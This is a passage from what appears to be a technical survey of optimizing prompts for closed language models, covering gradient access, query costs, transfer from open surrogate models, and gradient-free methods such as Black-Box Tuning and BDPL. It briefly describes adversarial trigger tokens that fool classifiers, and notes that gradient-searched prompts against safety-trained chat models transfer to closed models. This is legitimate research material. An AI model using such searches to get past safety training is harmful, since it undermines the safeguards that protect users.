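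The second premise depends on how the backward pass works. Let $J_\ell$ be the table of rates at which the outputs of layer $\ell$ change with its inputs, and let $J_{\text{out}}$ be the same for the last step, which turns vectors into scores. For a model with $N$ layers, the gradient at the input is

$$g = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_N^{\top}\, J_{\text{out}}^{\top}\,(p - y)$$

Here $p$ is the list of output probabilities, and $y$ has a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other token. The symbol $\top$ means transpose.

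A customer with full output scores can compute the last factor, $p - y$, which is where the backward pass starts. For "___ released the DirectX", its entry for Microsoft is 0.17 − 1 = −0.83 and its entry for "They" is about 0.09, so the loss would fall if Microsoft's score rose or the score of "They" fell. But every $J$ depends on the model's weights, and without them the customer can't work out which change to the prompt would move the scores in that direction.

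Customers can approximate the gradient from outputs alone by making extra queries, but AutoPrompt uses the exact gradient, so the second premise is correct for AutoPrompt.

The provider's option in the second premise would not require handing over any weights. The provider could compute the HotFlip estimates itself and return the 100 most promising tokens for each position. For a five-token prompt, that would be 500 tokens, which is short for a text API response. The customer would then test the shortlist with ordinary queries, without needing the embedding table.

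No provider in this comparison offers anything like it. The third premise is therefore true in late 2026, but it describes what companies have decided to sell, which can change. Google added log probabilities and then removed them for newer models, while OpenAI now returns them for some reasoning models if customers turn the reasoning off. A service that returned gradients would need extra computation and memory for the backward passes. Companies that worry about what log probabilities reveal would also have more reason to worry about gradients, which depend on the weights of every layer.

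The third premise also holds for fine-tuning, although the provider runs backward passes on the customer's examples. Gradients pass back through the layers much as they do in AutoPrompt, and the provider could compute them for the input embeddings with little extra work. But the service uses the gradients to change the weights and then discards them, so the customer gets a retrained model and no prompt.

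The conclusion covers only searches that run directly on the closed model. A customer can still find a prompt on an open model and try it on the closed one, or use a search that works from outputs. Outside auditors face the same limits as customers unless the company gives them more access.

### How many queries a gradient saves

For hard prompts, the gradient estimates how swapping a token would change the loss. A customer who gets log probabilities can measure that change directly by making the swap and querying the model, provided the right answer is among the tokens the API lists. But each swap takes a separate query for every example, so the number of queries grows quickly.

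Ebrahimi and colleagues calculated what the gradient saves in their beam search, which keeps $b$ versions of a text and makes up to $r$ changes. With gradients, it takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Without gradients, the search has to test every possible change at each step. For a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ characters, this takes about $brL|V|$ forward passes. Their beam kept 10 versions. With 5 changes to a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the two counts are

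$$br = 10 \times 5 = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad brL|V| = 10 \times 5 \times 200 \times 70 = 700{,}000$$

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so 50 of each take about as much as 150 forward passes. The search without gradients still needs over 4,000 times as much computation. This ratio grows only with the length of the text and the size of the alphabet, so the number of versions and changes doesn't affect it.

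Nobody would test all 700,000 changes, so a practical search has to test fewer, and may do worse as a result. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared their gradient search with one that changes characters at random and uses only the classifier's output. The gradient search fooled the classifier much more often. Retraining the classifier on randomly edited reports lowered the gradient search's success rate only from 98.2% to 95.6%, while retraining on reports edited using gradients lowered it to 69.3%. But random search is a weak baseline, and a search that used the results of its earlier queries should do better.

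AutoPrompt saves the most computation at the shortlisting step. Including the forward and backward pass used to make the shortlist, Shin and colleagues needed the equivalent of 13 to 103 trials for each position, depending on the shortlist's length. Trying BERT's whole vocabulary would take 30,000 trials, roughly 300 to 2,300 times as many.

The cost in dollars depends mostly on whether the model reasons. The table uses the standard prices in OpenAI's changelog and assumes 20 input tokens per query. GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off, answers in one token. For GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reasons, the table assumes 500 output tokens per answer.

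| Search | Queries | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 paraphrases on 950 facts, for one relation | 38,000 | $0.10 | $190 |
| The same for all 41 LAMA relations | 1.6 million | $4 | $7,900 |
| Every one-token change to a five-token prompt, on 1,000 facts | 150 million | $375 | $756,000 |

Even the brute-force round in the last row is affordable on a cheap model that answers without reasoning first. But it would take almost two days at 1,000 queries per second, and a search needs many such rounds. Newer models also tend to have vocabularies several times larger than BERT's, which multiplies the number of queries. Brute force is impractical for almost everyone with a reasoning model, which also returns no log probabilities, so each query gives less information.

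A customer without access to gradients can still cut these costs by getting the shortlist from another source, such as the model's own next-token predictions, which GReaTer uses. Skipping GReaTer's gradient step and testing every candidate would take at most 10 trials per position. This search would probably never find strange tokens like AutoPrompt's, but that may be an advantage for a company that has to maintain its prompts.

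### Open weights and the hardware to use them

When a company publishes a model's weights, everyone is allowed to compute gradients, but they still need the hardware to do it. In late October 2026, the French company Mistral released the trillion weights of Large 4 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). At the common precision of two bytes per weight, they take up 2,000 gigabytes. A large graphics processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a searcher needs at least 25 of them just to hold the weights, before running anything.

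The backward pass needs additional memory because it uses the intermediate results of every layer. By comparison, RoBERTa has 355 million weights, takes up about 0.7 gigabytes, and fits on an ordinary gaming computer.

Prompt search at least needs less memory than training. A standard training run stores gradients and running averages for every weight, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes for a model of this size. A prompt search doesn't need these extra numbers and can use a compressed copy of the model. At half a byte per weight, Large 4 would take up 500 gigabytes and fit on seven large processors. The gradients would then come from the compressed copy, which may rank tokens a little differently from the original, so it would be sensible to test the final prompts on the full model.

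People who lack the hardware can rent it. If a processor costs $3 an hour, 32 of them cost about $100 an hour, which a company or a well-funded laboratory can afford but most students cannot. Renting hardware would not help with GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI keeps the weights private.

Many users of large open models also reach them through an API, run by companies that sell access. If the API returns only text, they can't run AutoPrompt through it, even though the model's weights are public. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can move to their own or rented hardware when a search is worth the expense.

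Someone with a copy of an open model can also keep using the same prompt on the same weights indefinitely. API users depend on the provider to keep a model running. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Anyone who has searched for prompts on these models may then have to search again.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, so a searcher with enough hardware can compute gradients for a very capable model, but not for the most capable ones. Published experiments have used much smaller models. AutoPrompt, PEZ, GReaTer and BayesPO were all tested on models with at most 9 billion weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Large 4. How well their results carry over to models that large is mostly unknown, even when the weights are free to download.

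## Finding a prompt on an open model and using it on a closed one

A searcher who can't get gradients from a closed model can compute them on an open one, use them to find a prompt, and send that prompt to the closed model. The open model is called the surrogate and the closed model the target. The prompt transfers if it also works well on the target.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, write the target's score with a prompt $p$ as the surrogate's score plus a remainder:

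$$J_{\text{target}}(p) = J_{\text{surrogate}}(p) + \Delta(p)$$

If $\Delta$ were the same for every prompt, both models would have the same best prompt, even if one were far more accurate than the other. Transfer assumes that the models respond alike to the same tokens, so a change that helps one also helps the other. The search can undermine this assumption by picking a prompt that suits some quirk of the surrogate, and $\Delta$ is then especially low for that prompt.

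### What can differ between two models

Two models can give similar answers while reacting to different words. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models, including the closed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, yes-or-no questions about short passages. They compared the models' log odds, the difference between the log probabilities of the two answers. For a typical pair of models, the log odds of one accounted for 72% of the variance in the other's. When they deleted single words from the input and compared the resulting shifts in log odds, one model's shifts accounted for only 17% of the variance in the other's. This is discouraging for a gradient search, which picks tokens by estimating such shifts, but it doesn't directly predict how well prompts will transfer, because most single words in a passage matter little to any model.

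Tokenizers are one source of such differences. AutoPrompt can join word pieces into strings that are not words, such as "slalomgraphers" in "[S] contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in [O]", a prompt it found on BERT. Another model's tokenizer may split "slalomgraphers" differently, so the target receives tokens that the search never tested. Training data are another source. BERT learned from Wikipedia and books, and GPT-2 from web pages, so a phrase that is common in one model's data may be rare in the other's.

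Most closed models have also had instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Chlenski and colleagues compared Qwen models with and without it. The median log odds separated questions whose right answer was yes from those whose right answer was no only in the tuned models, and more so in larger ones. In the untuned models, the median stayed near zero for both kinds of question at every size. A surrogate without instruction tuning may therefore be a poor guide to a target that has had it.

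A provider can put a hidden system prompt, or standing instructions, in front of the customer's text. The searcher could try to imitate this by giving the surrogate made-up instructions, but Chlenski and colleagues found that adding the same system prompt shifts different models' answers in different ways. In a test with ten system prompts, the shifts in one model accounted for an average of only 9% of the variance in another's shifts.

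### Early transfers

Jiang and colleagues, who combined several wordings of each fact using learned weights, also tried one model's weights on another. With weights learned on BERT-large, BERT-base got 40.1% of the facts right, slightly more than the 39.6% it got with its own weights. That was the best result among four sets of prompts. On the other three, BERT-large's weights lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The loss was larger for ERNIE, a model of similar size with added information about named people and places, which fell from 43.8% to 40.5% with weights from BERT-base. These losses are small, but the wordings had come from Wikipedia and translation software, so the experiment tested only whether models do well with the same wordings from a mostly sensible list.

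Wallace and colleagues transferred tokens between classifiers that label a second sentence as following from a first, contradicting it, or doing neither. They searched for the tokens using the gradients of two classifiers and tested them on a third. Putting the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut the third classifier's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from the first.

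However, all three classifiers had learned from the same dataset, in which "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions. The trigger worked on all three because they had learned that association. Someone searching for a prompt for a closed model usually can't find a surrogate with the same training data.

### Fact-retrieval prompts on 15 models

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues ran the most thorough early test in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023). They used AutoPrompt to find five-token prompts for the 41 LAMA relations on each of 15 models, then tried each model's prompts on the others. The models included several relatives of BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and text-to-text models such as T5 and BART. To make the comparison fair, they kept only facts whose answer was a single token in every model, which left about 25,000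 test facts.

They also tried to remedy this by using different models for AutoPrompt's proposing and scoring steps. The best combination used BERT-base to propose tokens and T5-large to score them. The table shows accuracy on six of the models and the average over all 15.

| Target | Handwritten | Search on the target | Search on BERT-base | BERT-base proposes, T5-large scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
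| BERT-base | 34.8% | 50.1% | 50.1% | 41.1% |
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 49.5% | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6% | 44.1% | 37.8% | 38.6% |
| BART-large | 27.1% | 26.6% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 44.5% |
| Average of 15 | 22.0% | 32.6% | 26.9% | 29.5% |

The prompts found on BERT-base got 50.1% of the facts right on that model but averaged only 26.9% across models, the same score as always giving the most common answer for each relation. They transferred well to BERT-large and less well to other kinds of model, but on average they still beat the handwritten prompts.

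Prompts found with a larger surrogate model tended to lose more accuracy on other models, with a correlation of 0.6. Rakotonirina and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

The mixture's averages include the two models used in it. On the 13 others, the mixture averages 27.4%, compared with 24.7% for prompts from BERT-base alone and about 31% for prompts found on each target. The mixture therefore recovers a little under half of the loss. The result also depends heavily on which models are used. When GPT-2 Medium scored BERT-base's proposals, the average over all 15 models was 27.0%, almost the same as with BERT-base alone. When T5-large proposed and GPT-2 Medium scored, the average was 16.0%, worse than with T5-large alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the proposing model matters more, since the scoring model can only choose from the proposals.

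### Why searching on several models can help

Suppose that one token lowers the loss by 0.9 on the first surrogate but raises it by 0.3 on the second, while another token lowers it by 0.5 on both. A search on the first surrogate alone picks the first token. A search that averages the two losses picks the second, because its average improvement is 0.5 instead of 0.3. Averaging therefore tends to reject tokens that work only because of one model's quirks. Whether the chosen token also works on a third model depends on whether that model shares what the two surrogates have in common, which may be why some mixtures of surrogates fail.

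In their experiment, Wallace and colleagues could average the gradients of the two gradient-trained classifiers because both used the same word vectors. Averaging isn't possible with BERT and T5, whose tokenizers and embeddings differ. Passing proposals from one model to the other as text avoids the problem.

Wallace and colleagues also searched for words that, placed before a passage, would make a question-answering model reply "New York" to any question beginning with "where". Words found on one model worked on 47% of questions for that model but only 6–9% for three others. When the search used two copies of the first model, trained from different random starting points, the rates on the other three were 14%, 31% and 8%. The uneven gain is unsurprising because two copies of one model share most of their quirks. For "why" questions, searching on two copies returned the same words as searching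 on one.

### Readable and unreadable prompts

The direct comparison by Rakotonirina and colleagues gives little evidence that readable prompts transfer better, even though every model has learned from ordinary English. They took the best single prompts from Jiang and colleagues' method, chosen on BERT-large, and tried them on all 15 models. These prompts averaged 24.0%, about 5 points less than when the method chose prompts separately for each model. AutoPrompt's prompts lost about 6 points but still scored higher, at 26.9%. The readable prompts did better on only 4 of the 15 models.

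The unreadable prompts are partly meaningful, which may explain why they transfer at all. About 82% of the strings in BERT-base's prompts were real English words, and the prompt for company headquarters ended with "headquartered in". Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found more generally that the last token of a machine-made prompt is often intelligible and has a strong effect. The share of real words rose to 86% in the best mixture, but it was 89% in the mixture of BERT-base and GPT-2 Medium, which hardly transferred better than BERT-base alone, so a high share of real words is not enough to make prompts transfer well.

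In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) started from ordinary prompts and searched for unreadable ones that lead a model to similar outputs. The unreadable prompts also transferred between models. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that such transfer happens because current models share a general architecture and some of their web data. Researchers have also run gradient searches against safety-trained chat models, and the resulting prompts have transferred unevenly to closed models.

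Soft prompts transfer far worse than either kind of text. With vectors trained on BERT-base, that model got 48% of the facts right, a compressed version of BERT got 12%, and five other models with embeddings of the same length got less than 5%.

### Transfer between current models

Most recent studies transfer readable prompts that a language model wrote and revised during the search. The study closest to this section's problem is *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), in which prompts for five reasoning tasks were found on the open model DeepSeek-V3 and then used on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The transferred prompts usually beat the starting prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse.

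Newer results are mixed. Oved and colleagues searched for prompts by having a cheap model answer the test questions and a strong model revise the prompt. They compared the resulting prompts with ones from a search that used the more expensive target model throughout. The prompts from the cheap search did at least as well in 36 of 48 cases and scored 2.8% higher on average. The approach also worked when the cheap model was the open Qwen3-8B and the targets were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

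Chlenski and colleagues, by contrast, found that prompts optimized for one of their 11 models lowered accuracy on the others by 1.4 points on average. Both teams searched with GEPA but measured success differently. Chlenski and colleagues compared each transferred prompt with the target's starting prompt, while Oved and colleagues compared it with the prompt found by searching on the target itself. Under the second measure, a transferred prompt can count as a match when neither search helped. This happened on Oved and colleagues' competition mathematics problems, where the starting prompt scored within 1 to 4 points of every optimized one. Chlenski and colleagues also ran much shorter searches, of 20 steps with 20 examples each.

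The model that writes the prompt may also matter. On a test of following instructions, Oved and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano as the surrogate and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. When Haiku wrote the revisions, the final prompt scored 39.5% on Haiku. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them, it scored 54.6%, close to the 56.0% from a search that also tested every prompt on Haiku. Oved and colleagues suspect that a weak surrogate fails when a prompt is vague, so the model writing the prompt makes it more explicit, which also helps stronger models. Their only evidence is a correlation, in that prompts from the searches that used the surrogate were longer and contained more commands and prohibitions.

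A prompt that greatly improves accuracy on the surrogate can still lower it on other models. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimized prompts for solving chess puzzles and tried them on other models. Of 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 left it unchanged. The prompt with the largest gain on the model it was optimized on, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. The only prompt that raised accuracy on all seven others was optimized on Jev, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves and writes no text. A search on Jev can't gain anything by improving the format of the answers, so its prompt may have had to contain more general chess advice. Lesort and colleagues selected prompts on the same puzzles that they used to test transfer, which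 may make the results look slightly better than they should.

Related models seem to be better surrogates, though not reliably. Cheng, Li and colleagues report in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes do well with similar prompts, so a small model can choose prompts for a larger one. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), prompts that made the small Qwen3-1.7B write more varied and original text did the same for two much larger Qwen3 models. By contrast, prompts found on Llama and Mistral models gave Qwen3-1.7B only about two-thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts did. But *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best templates did not transfer even within a family. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked, and one such prompt, found on Qwen2.5-32B, failed on all five other models,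 including a larger one from the same family.

### Scoring on the closed model

Transfer lets the searcher propose prompts without the target's gradients, but the results vary so much that each prompt must still be scored on the target before it is chosen. Scoring 20 candidates on 200 examples takes 4,000 queries, or about $20 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the prices and answer lengths assumed earlier. The handwritten prompt should be one of the candidates. With 200 examples and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, which is as large as many of the gains in these studies, so the best few candidates need a larger test.

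The target model can also score candidates during the search. In the mixture of BERT-base and T5-large, BERT-base proposed tokens and T5-large only scored them, which takes no gradients. The resulting prompts got 44.5% of the facts right on T5-large, compared with 42.0% for prompts found using T5-large's own gradients. GPT-2 Medium also did better when it scored BERT-base's proposals than when it supplied its own, with 22.5% against 18.6%. A closed model could score candidates in the same way, but this would take many more queries. With 1,000 rounds of 10 candidates, each tested on 50 facts, one relation takes 500,000 queries, which would cost about $2,500 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Because GPT-6.1 Sol returns no log probabilities, the searcher would have to score candidates by accuracy.

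Queries can also improve a prompt after it has transferred. Wallace and colleagues started with words that made one of the models left out of the search answer "New York" on 31% of questions. They deleted some of the words while checking the effect on that model, and the shorter version worked on 51%. *PromptBridge* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates the adjustment by learning a mapping that turns a prompt for one model into an optimized prompt for another. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about the meaning of a task usually transferred unchanged, while rules about the output format and features specific to one provider had to be adapted.

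## Estimating a gradient from outputs alone

A surrogate's gradient may be a poor approximation of the closed model's. The searcher can instead estimate the closed model's gradient by changing the input, querying the model again and comparing the outputs. Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only a function's values, not its gradient.

### Finite differences

The simplest estimate changes one number of the input by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and divides the change in loss by $\varepsilon$:

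$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(\dots, x_i + \varepsilon, \dots) - L(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

In the worked example from the token searches, the embedding was (0.2, 0.5), the loss 1.5 and the gradient (2, −1). Someone who doesn't know the gradient can estimate it by querying the model at (0.21, 0.5), where the loss is about 1.52, and at (0.2, 0.51), where it is about 1.49. Dividing the changes in loss by 0.01 gives 2 and −1. This method takes one query for the starting point plus one for each number in the embedding, so three in this example. A soft prompt of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each has 51,200 numbers, so a single estimate takes 51,201 queries, whereas one backward pass would give the whole gradient.

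A cheaper estimate changes all the numbers at once, in a random direction $u$:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{L(x + \varepsilon u) - L(x)}{\varepsilon}\, u$$

Suppose a coin toss sets each entry of $u$ to 1 or −1. In the example, the direction (1, 1) has a slope of 2 − 1 = 1, so the estimate is (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) has a slope of 3, so the estimate is (3, −3). The two opposite directions give the same two estimates. Neither estimate is close to the gradient (2, −1), but their average equals it.

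Each of these estimates needs only two queries, but the noise grows with the number of dimensions. With 51,200 numbers, a typical estimate is about 226 (the square root of 51,200) times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it points in irrelevant directions. The searcher has to average about 51,000 estimates to make the noise as small as the gradient, or take tiny steps and hope the errors cancel out. Using random directions therefore spreads the queries over more steps, but a search in high dimensions still needs many queries.

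Text-only answers make the gradient harder to estimate. If the searcher measures accuracy on 32 examples, the score can change only in steps of 3.1 percentage points. A tiny change to the prompt usually leaves the score the same, which gives an estimated slope of zero, but occasionally it changes whether one answer is correct, which gives a huge slope. Randomness in the answers also adds error, which the formula magnifies by dividing by $\varepsilon$. If each measured loss is off by about 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the slope is off by about 7, while the slopes in the example are only 2 and −1. A hard prompt also can't change by 0.01, because it consists of whole tokens.

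### Black-Box Tuning

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, made the search for a soft prompt manageable by greatly reducing the number of dimensions. They used RoBERTa-large, with a fixed text template such as "It was ___" and 50 vectors in front of the input. Instead of searching over all 51,200 numbers, they searched over a list $z$ of 500 numbers and computed the prompt from it:

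$$P = Az + P_0$$

Here $P_0$ is a starting prompt, usually the embeddings of 50 random tokens, and $A$ is a fixed 51,200 × 500 table of random numbers. Changing any one of the 500 numbers in $z$ moves all 50 vectors at once in a fixed random pattern. With only 500 numbers to adjust, the method can't reach most possible prompts, so it relies on a good one being among those it can reach. Sun and colleagues had reason to expect this, because earlier research had found that training a few hundred numbers, spread randomly over all of RoBERTa's weights, gave 90% of the performance of training every weight.

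They searched for $z$ with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that never computes a slope. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible values of $z$ and repeats three steps:

1. Draw 20 candidates from the distribution.
2. Compute the loss of the prompt that each candidate gives.
3. Move the centre of the distribution towards the better candidates, and stretch it in the directions that led to improvements.

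The standard budget was 8,000 API calls, or 400 rounds. Each call runs one prompt on the entire training set, so it is larger than a query to a commercial API. With 16 examples for each of two sentiment labels, 8,000 calls process 256,000 inputs.

The table shows results on three of the seven tasks and the average over all seven. The SNLI task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. A dash means the starting prompt was the usual random one, so the score is unchanged.

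| Method | SST-2 | AG News | SNLI | Average of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten prompt | 79.8 | 77.0 | 31.1 | 62.6 |
| Prompt tuning (gradients) | 68.2 | 84.8 | 36.1 | 63.5 |
| Black-Box Tuning | 89.6 | 81.5 | 46.6 | 73.0 |
| Training all the weights | 85.4 | 86.4 | 54.6 | 78.9 |
| Prompt tuning, pre-trained start | – | – | 64.6 | 74.4 |
| Black-Box Tuning, pre-trained start | – | – | 83.8 | 83.9 |

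A search without gradients beats prompt tuning by almost 10 points, which is odd because both adjust the same 50 vectors. Sun and colleagues suspect that gradient training fits the few examples too closely. Poor settings could be another reason, since prompt tuning did worse on SST-2 than the handwritten prompt it was supposed to improve. Sun and colleagues used a far lower learning rate than Lester and colleagues, and RoBERTa-large is far smaller than the models on which prompt tuning works best. When Sun and colleagues used 64 examples per label and a different learning rate, gradient training did slightly worse than the search on SST-2 but better on AG News. The result is therefore weak evidence that gradients are a handicap, though it is good evidence that 8,000 calls can find a useful soft prompt.

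### How the starting prompt was trained

The paper's claim to beat full training depends on the last row of the table. For the three tasks with sentence pairs, the search started from a prompt trained on MNLI, a public dataset of about 393,000 sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI. The search on SNLI itself used only 48 training examples. This start raised Black-Box Tuning's score on SNLI from 46.6 to 83.8 and its seven-task average above that of full training. The comparison isn't fair, because full training didn't use MNLI.

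The original paper doesn't describe how the starting prompt was trained. Sun, He and colleagues (2022) list it among the "gradient-based components" of the earlier method in *BBTv2*, a follow-up with the same lead author. They acknowledge that without this prompt, Black-Box Tuning falls well behind full training on these tasks. Someone therefore had to run backward passes through the model before the gradient-free search began, which a customer of a closed model couldn't do.

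BBTv2 does not need a pre-trained starting prompt. It adds 50 vectors at each of RoBERTa's 24 layers, or 1.2 million numbers in total, and controls each layer's vectors through a separate set of 500 numbers. CMA-ES adjusts these sets one layer at a time. With 8,000 calls, BBTv2 averaged 79.0 on the same seven tasks, about the same as full training, which averaged 78.9. The original method averaged 71.9 in this comparison, lower than before because it was limited to 8,000 calls on a task with 14 labels, for which it had previously used 20,000.

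The choice of random table $A$ also affects the results. On BERT-large, the original method got every SST-2 training example right but barely improved its accuracy on new ones. BBTv2 scales the random numbers to match the spread of the model's own embeddings. This helped, but it requires some knowledge of those embeddings. Zheng, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Prompt Tuning with Subspace Learning*, replace the random table with one trained by gradient descent on similar tasks. They suggest that a provider could train this table once and let many customers use it in their own searches.

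All these methods are hard to use in practice because they send vectors and need output scores in return. Sun and colleagues motivated their work with GPT-3, but they ran it on RoBERTa-large, an open model that they treated as closed. Diao and colleagues, whose method comes next, point out that GPT-3's API accepted only text. BBTv2 is even further from working with a real API because it inserts vectors at every layer. ZOT, which tunes a soft prompt with finite differences, and ZO-PoG, which combines this kind of tuning with a search over real tokens, also need vector inputs.

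CMA-ES may also work less well on current APIs. Sun and colleagues point out that it succeeded in a low-noise setting, where the same prompt always received the same score because every call used all the training examples. When a reasoning model samples its answers at a fixed temperature, the same prompt can get different scores. Even without this noise, searches guided by accuracy did clearly worse than searches guided by the loss on both tasks where Sun and colleagues compared them.

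### Sampling tokens instead of moving vectors

*Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (Diao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces Black-box Discrete Prompt Learning (BDPL), which searches over real tokens. Because tokens are discrete, BDPL adjusts the probabilities of choosing them, which can vary continuously. It keeps a list of candidate words and phrases, with a probability for each candidate at each position in the prompt. It samples prompts from these probabilities, queries the model with them, and raises the probabilities of the candidates that did well.

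Let $P(T)$ be the probability of drawing prompt $T$, and $L(T)$ its loss. BDPL tries to lower the average loss, $\sum_T P(T)\,L(T)$. Because $\nabla P(T) = P(T)\,\nabla \log P(T)$, the gradient of this average is

$$\nabla \sum_T P(T)\,L(T) = \sum_T P(T)\,L(T)\,\nabla \log P(T)$$

The right side is an average over random prompts, so the searcher can estimate it by drawing a few prompts and averaging $L(T)\,\nabla \log P(T)$, which gives the score-function estimator. The searcher takes the gradient with respect to its own probabilities, and the language model supplies only the number $L(T)$.

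Take a prompt with a single position and two equally likely tokens, A with a loss of 0.9 and B with a loss of 0.4. Let $q$ be the probability of A. The average loss is $0.9q + 0.4(1 - q)$, which is 0.65 at $q = 0.5$ and rises with $q$ at a rate of 0.5. The searcher, who doesn't know the losses in advance, gets one of two estimates:

- If the draw is A, the derivative of $\log q$ is $1/q = 2$, so the estimate is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.
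- If the draw is B, the derivative of $\log(1 - q)$ is $-1/(1 - q) = -2$, so the estimate is $0.4 \times (-2) = -0.8$.

The two estimates average 0.5, as they should, but the estimate from B has the wrong sign, and following it would make the worse token more likely. This happens because both losses are positive, so following the estimate from either draw lowers the probability of the token that was drawn.

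Subtracting the average loss of 0.65 fixes this. Drawing A now gives $(0.9 - 0.65) \times 2 = 0.5$, and drawing B gives $(0.4 - 0.65) \times (-2) = 0.5$. Both estimates equal the true gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, $q$ falls from 0.50 to 0.45, the probability of B rises to 0.55, and the average loss drops from 0.65 to 0.625.

In practice, the searcher has to estimate the average loss from the same draws. BDPL draws $I$ prompts, subtracts their mean loss from each loss, adds up the resulting terms and divides by $I - 1$. With two draws in the example, the estimate is 0 when both are the same token, which happens half the time, and 1 otherwise. The average is still 0.5, but the estimate is noisy again.

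The gradient estimate is even noisier for a real prompt, because a single loss scores all the positions together. A useless word in a good prompt gets credit for the words around it. Diao and colleagues found that long candidate lists made the search unstable, so they kept only 50 to 200 candidates, taken from words and phrases in the training texts. BDPL also samples the word at each position independently, so it can't directly learn that two words work well only as a pair.

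The two kinds of estimate in this section are closely related. Using a finite difference in a random direction also means trying a random point near the current one and moving according to its score. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that zeroth-order search with finite differences is equivalent to a one-step form of policy optimization, the branch of reinforcement learning that BDPL's estimator comes from.

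### BDPL on GPT-3

Diao and colleagues ran BDPL on four sizes of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. The table shows average scores over 11 classification tasks with few labelled examples.

| GPT-3 model | Handwritten prompt | Examples in the prompt | BDPL | OpenAI's fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada (smallest) | 28.0 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| Babbage | 35.6 | 38.1 | 43.0 | 40.7 |
| Curie | 38.1 | 41.6 | 44.8 | 45.0 |
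| Davinci (largest) | 44.0 | 49.8 | 55.0 | 57.2 |

BDPL beat the handwritten prompts by 7 to 11 points and came close to fine-tuning. On Davinci, training and testing cost about $162 with BDPL and $423 with fine-tuning. Putting examples in the prompt also cost more than BDPL, at $206, because every query had to include them.

The prompts are word lists with no evident meaning. The one for judging whether a sentence is grammatical began "as time game second family group company". Nothing in BDPL's probabilities favours readable text.

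On RoBERTa-large, with at most 8,000 calls, BDPL averaged 45.8 over the same tasks, compared with 43.1 for Black-Box Tuning and 40.8 for AutoPrompt, which uses real gradients. Training all the weights gave 51.5. Diao and colleagues believe the gradient methods overfit the few examples. If so, AutoPrompt's lower score reflects the lack of data and is weak evidence of how useful exact gradients are when data is plentiful.

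BDPL's main experiments used the ordinary loss, which requires label probabilities that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return. The estimator never differentiates $L(T)$, so it would still work if the loss were replaced by whether each answer is right or wrong. However, each draw would provide less information about the prompt, so the search would need more draws.

### Training a model to write the prompt

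BDPL stores its probabilities in a table, but a neural network can replace the table and choose each token based on the tokens before it. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds a small trainable layer to distilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million weights, and keeps the rest of the model fixed. This model writes a prompt of two or five tokens, a second model uses the prompt to classify texts, and the results serve as a reward for training the layer. The backward pass runs only through distilGPT-2, so the method works even when the second model can only be queried.

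Most of the difficulty was in designing the reward. If the reward is just the probability of the correct label, the search may settle on a prompt that makes one label very likely for every input. Deng and colleagues instead used the difference between the probability of the correct label and the highest probability of any other label. They multiplied this difference by a large number when the answer was right, so that getting more examples right raises the reward more than becoming more confident about a few.

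In a different task, rewriting sentences in another style, some inputs were much easier than others, so a bad prompt could look good on an easy input. Deng and colleagues therefore subtracted the average reward of other prompts on the same input from each prompt's reward, then divided the difference by the standard deviation. Training often collapsed without this adjustment. BDPL uses the same idea when it subtracts the average loss.

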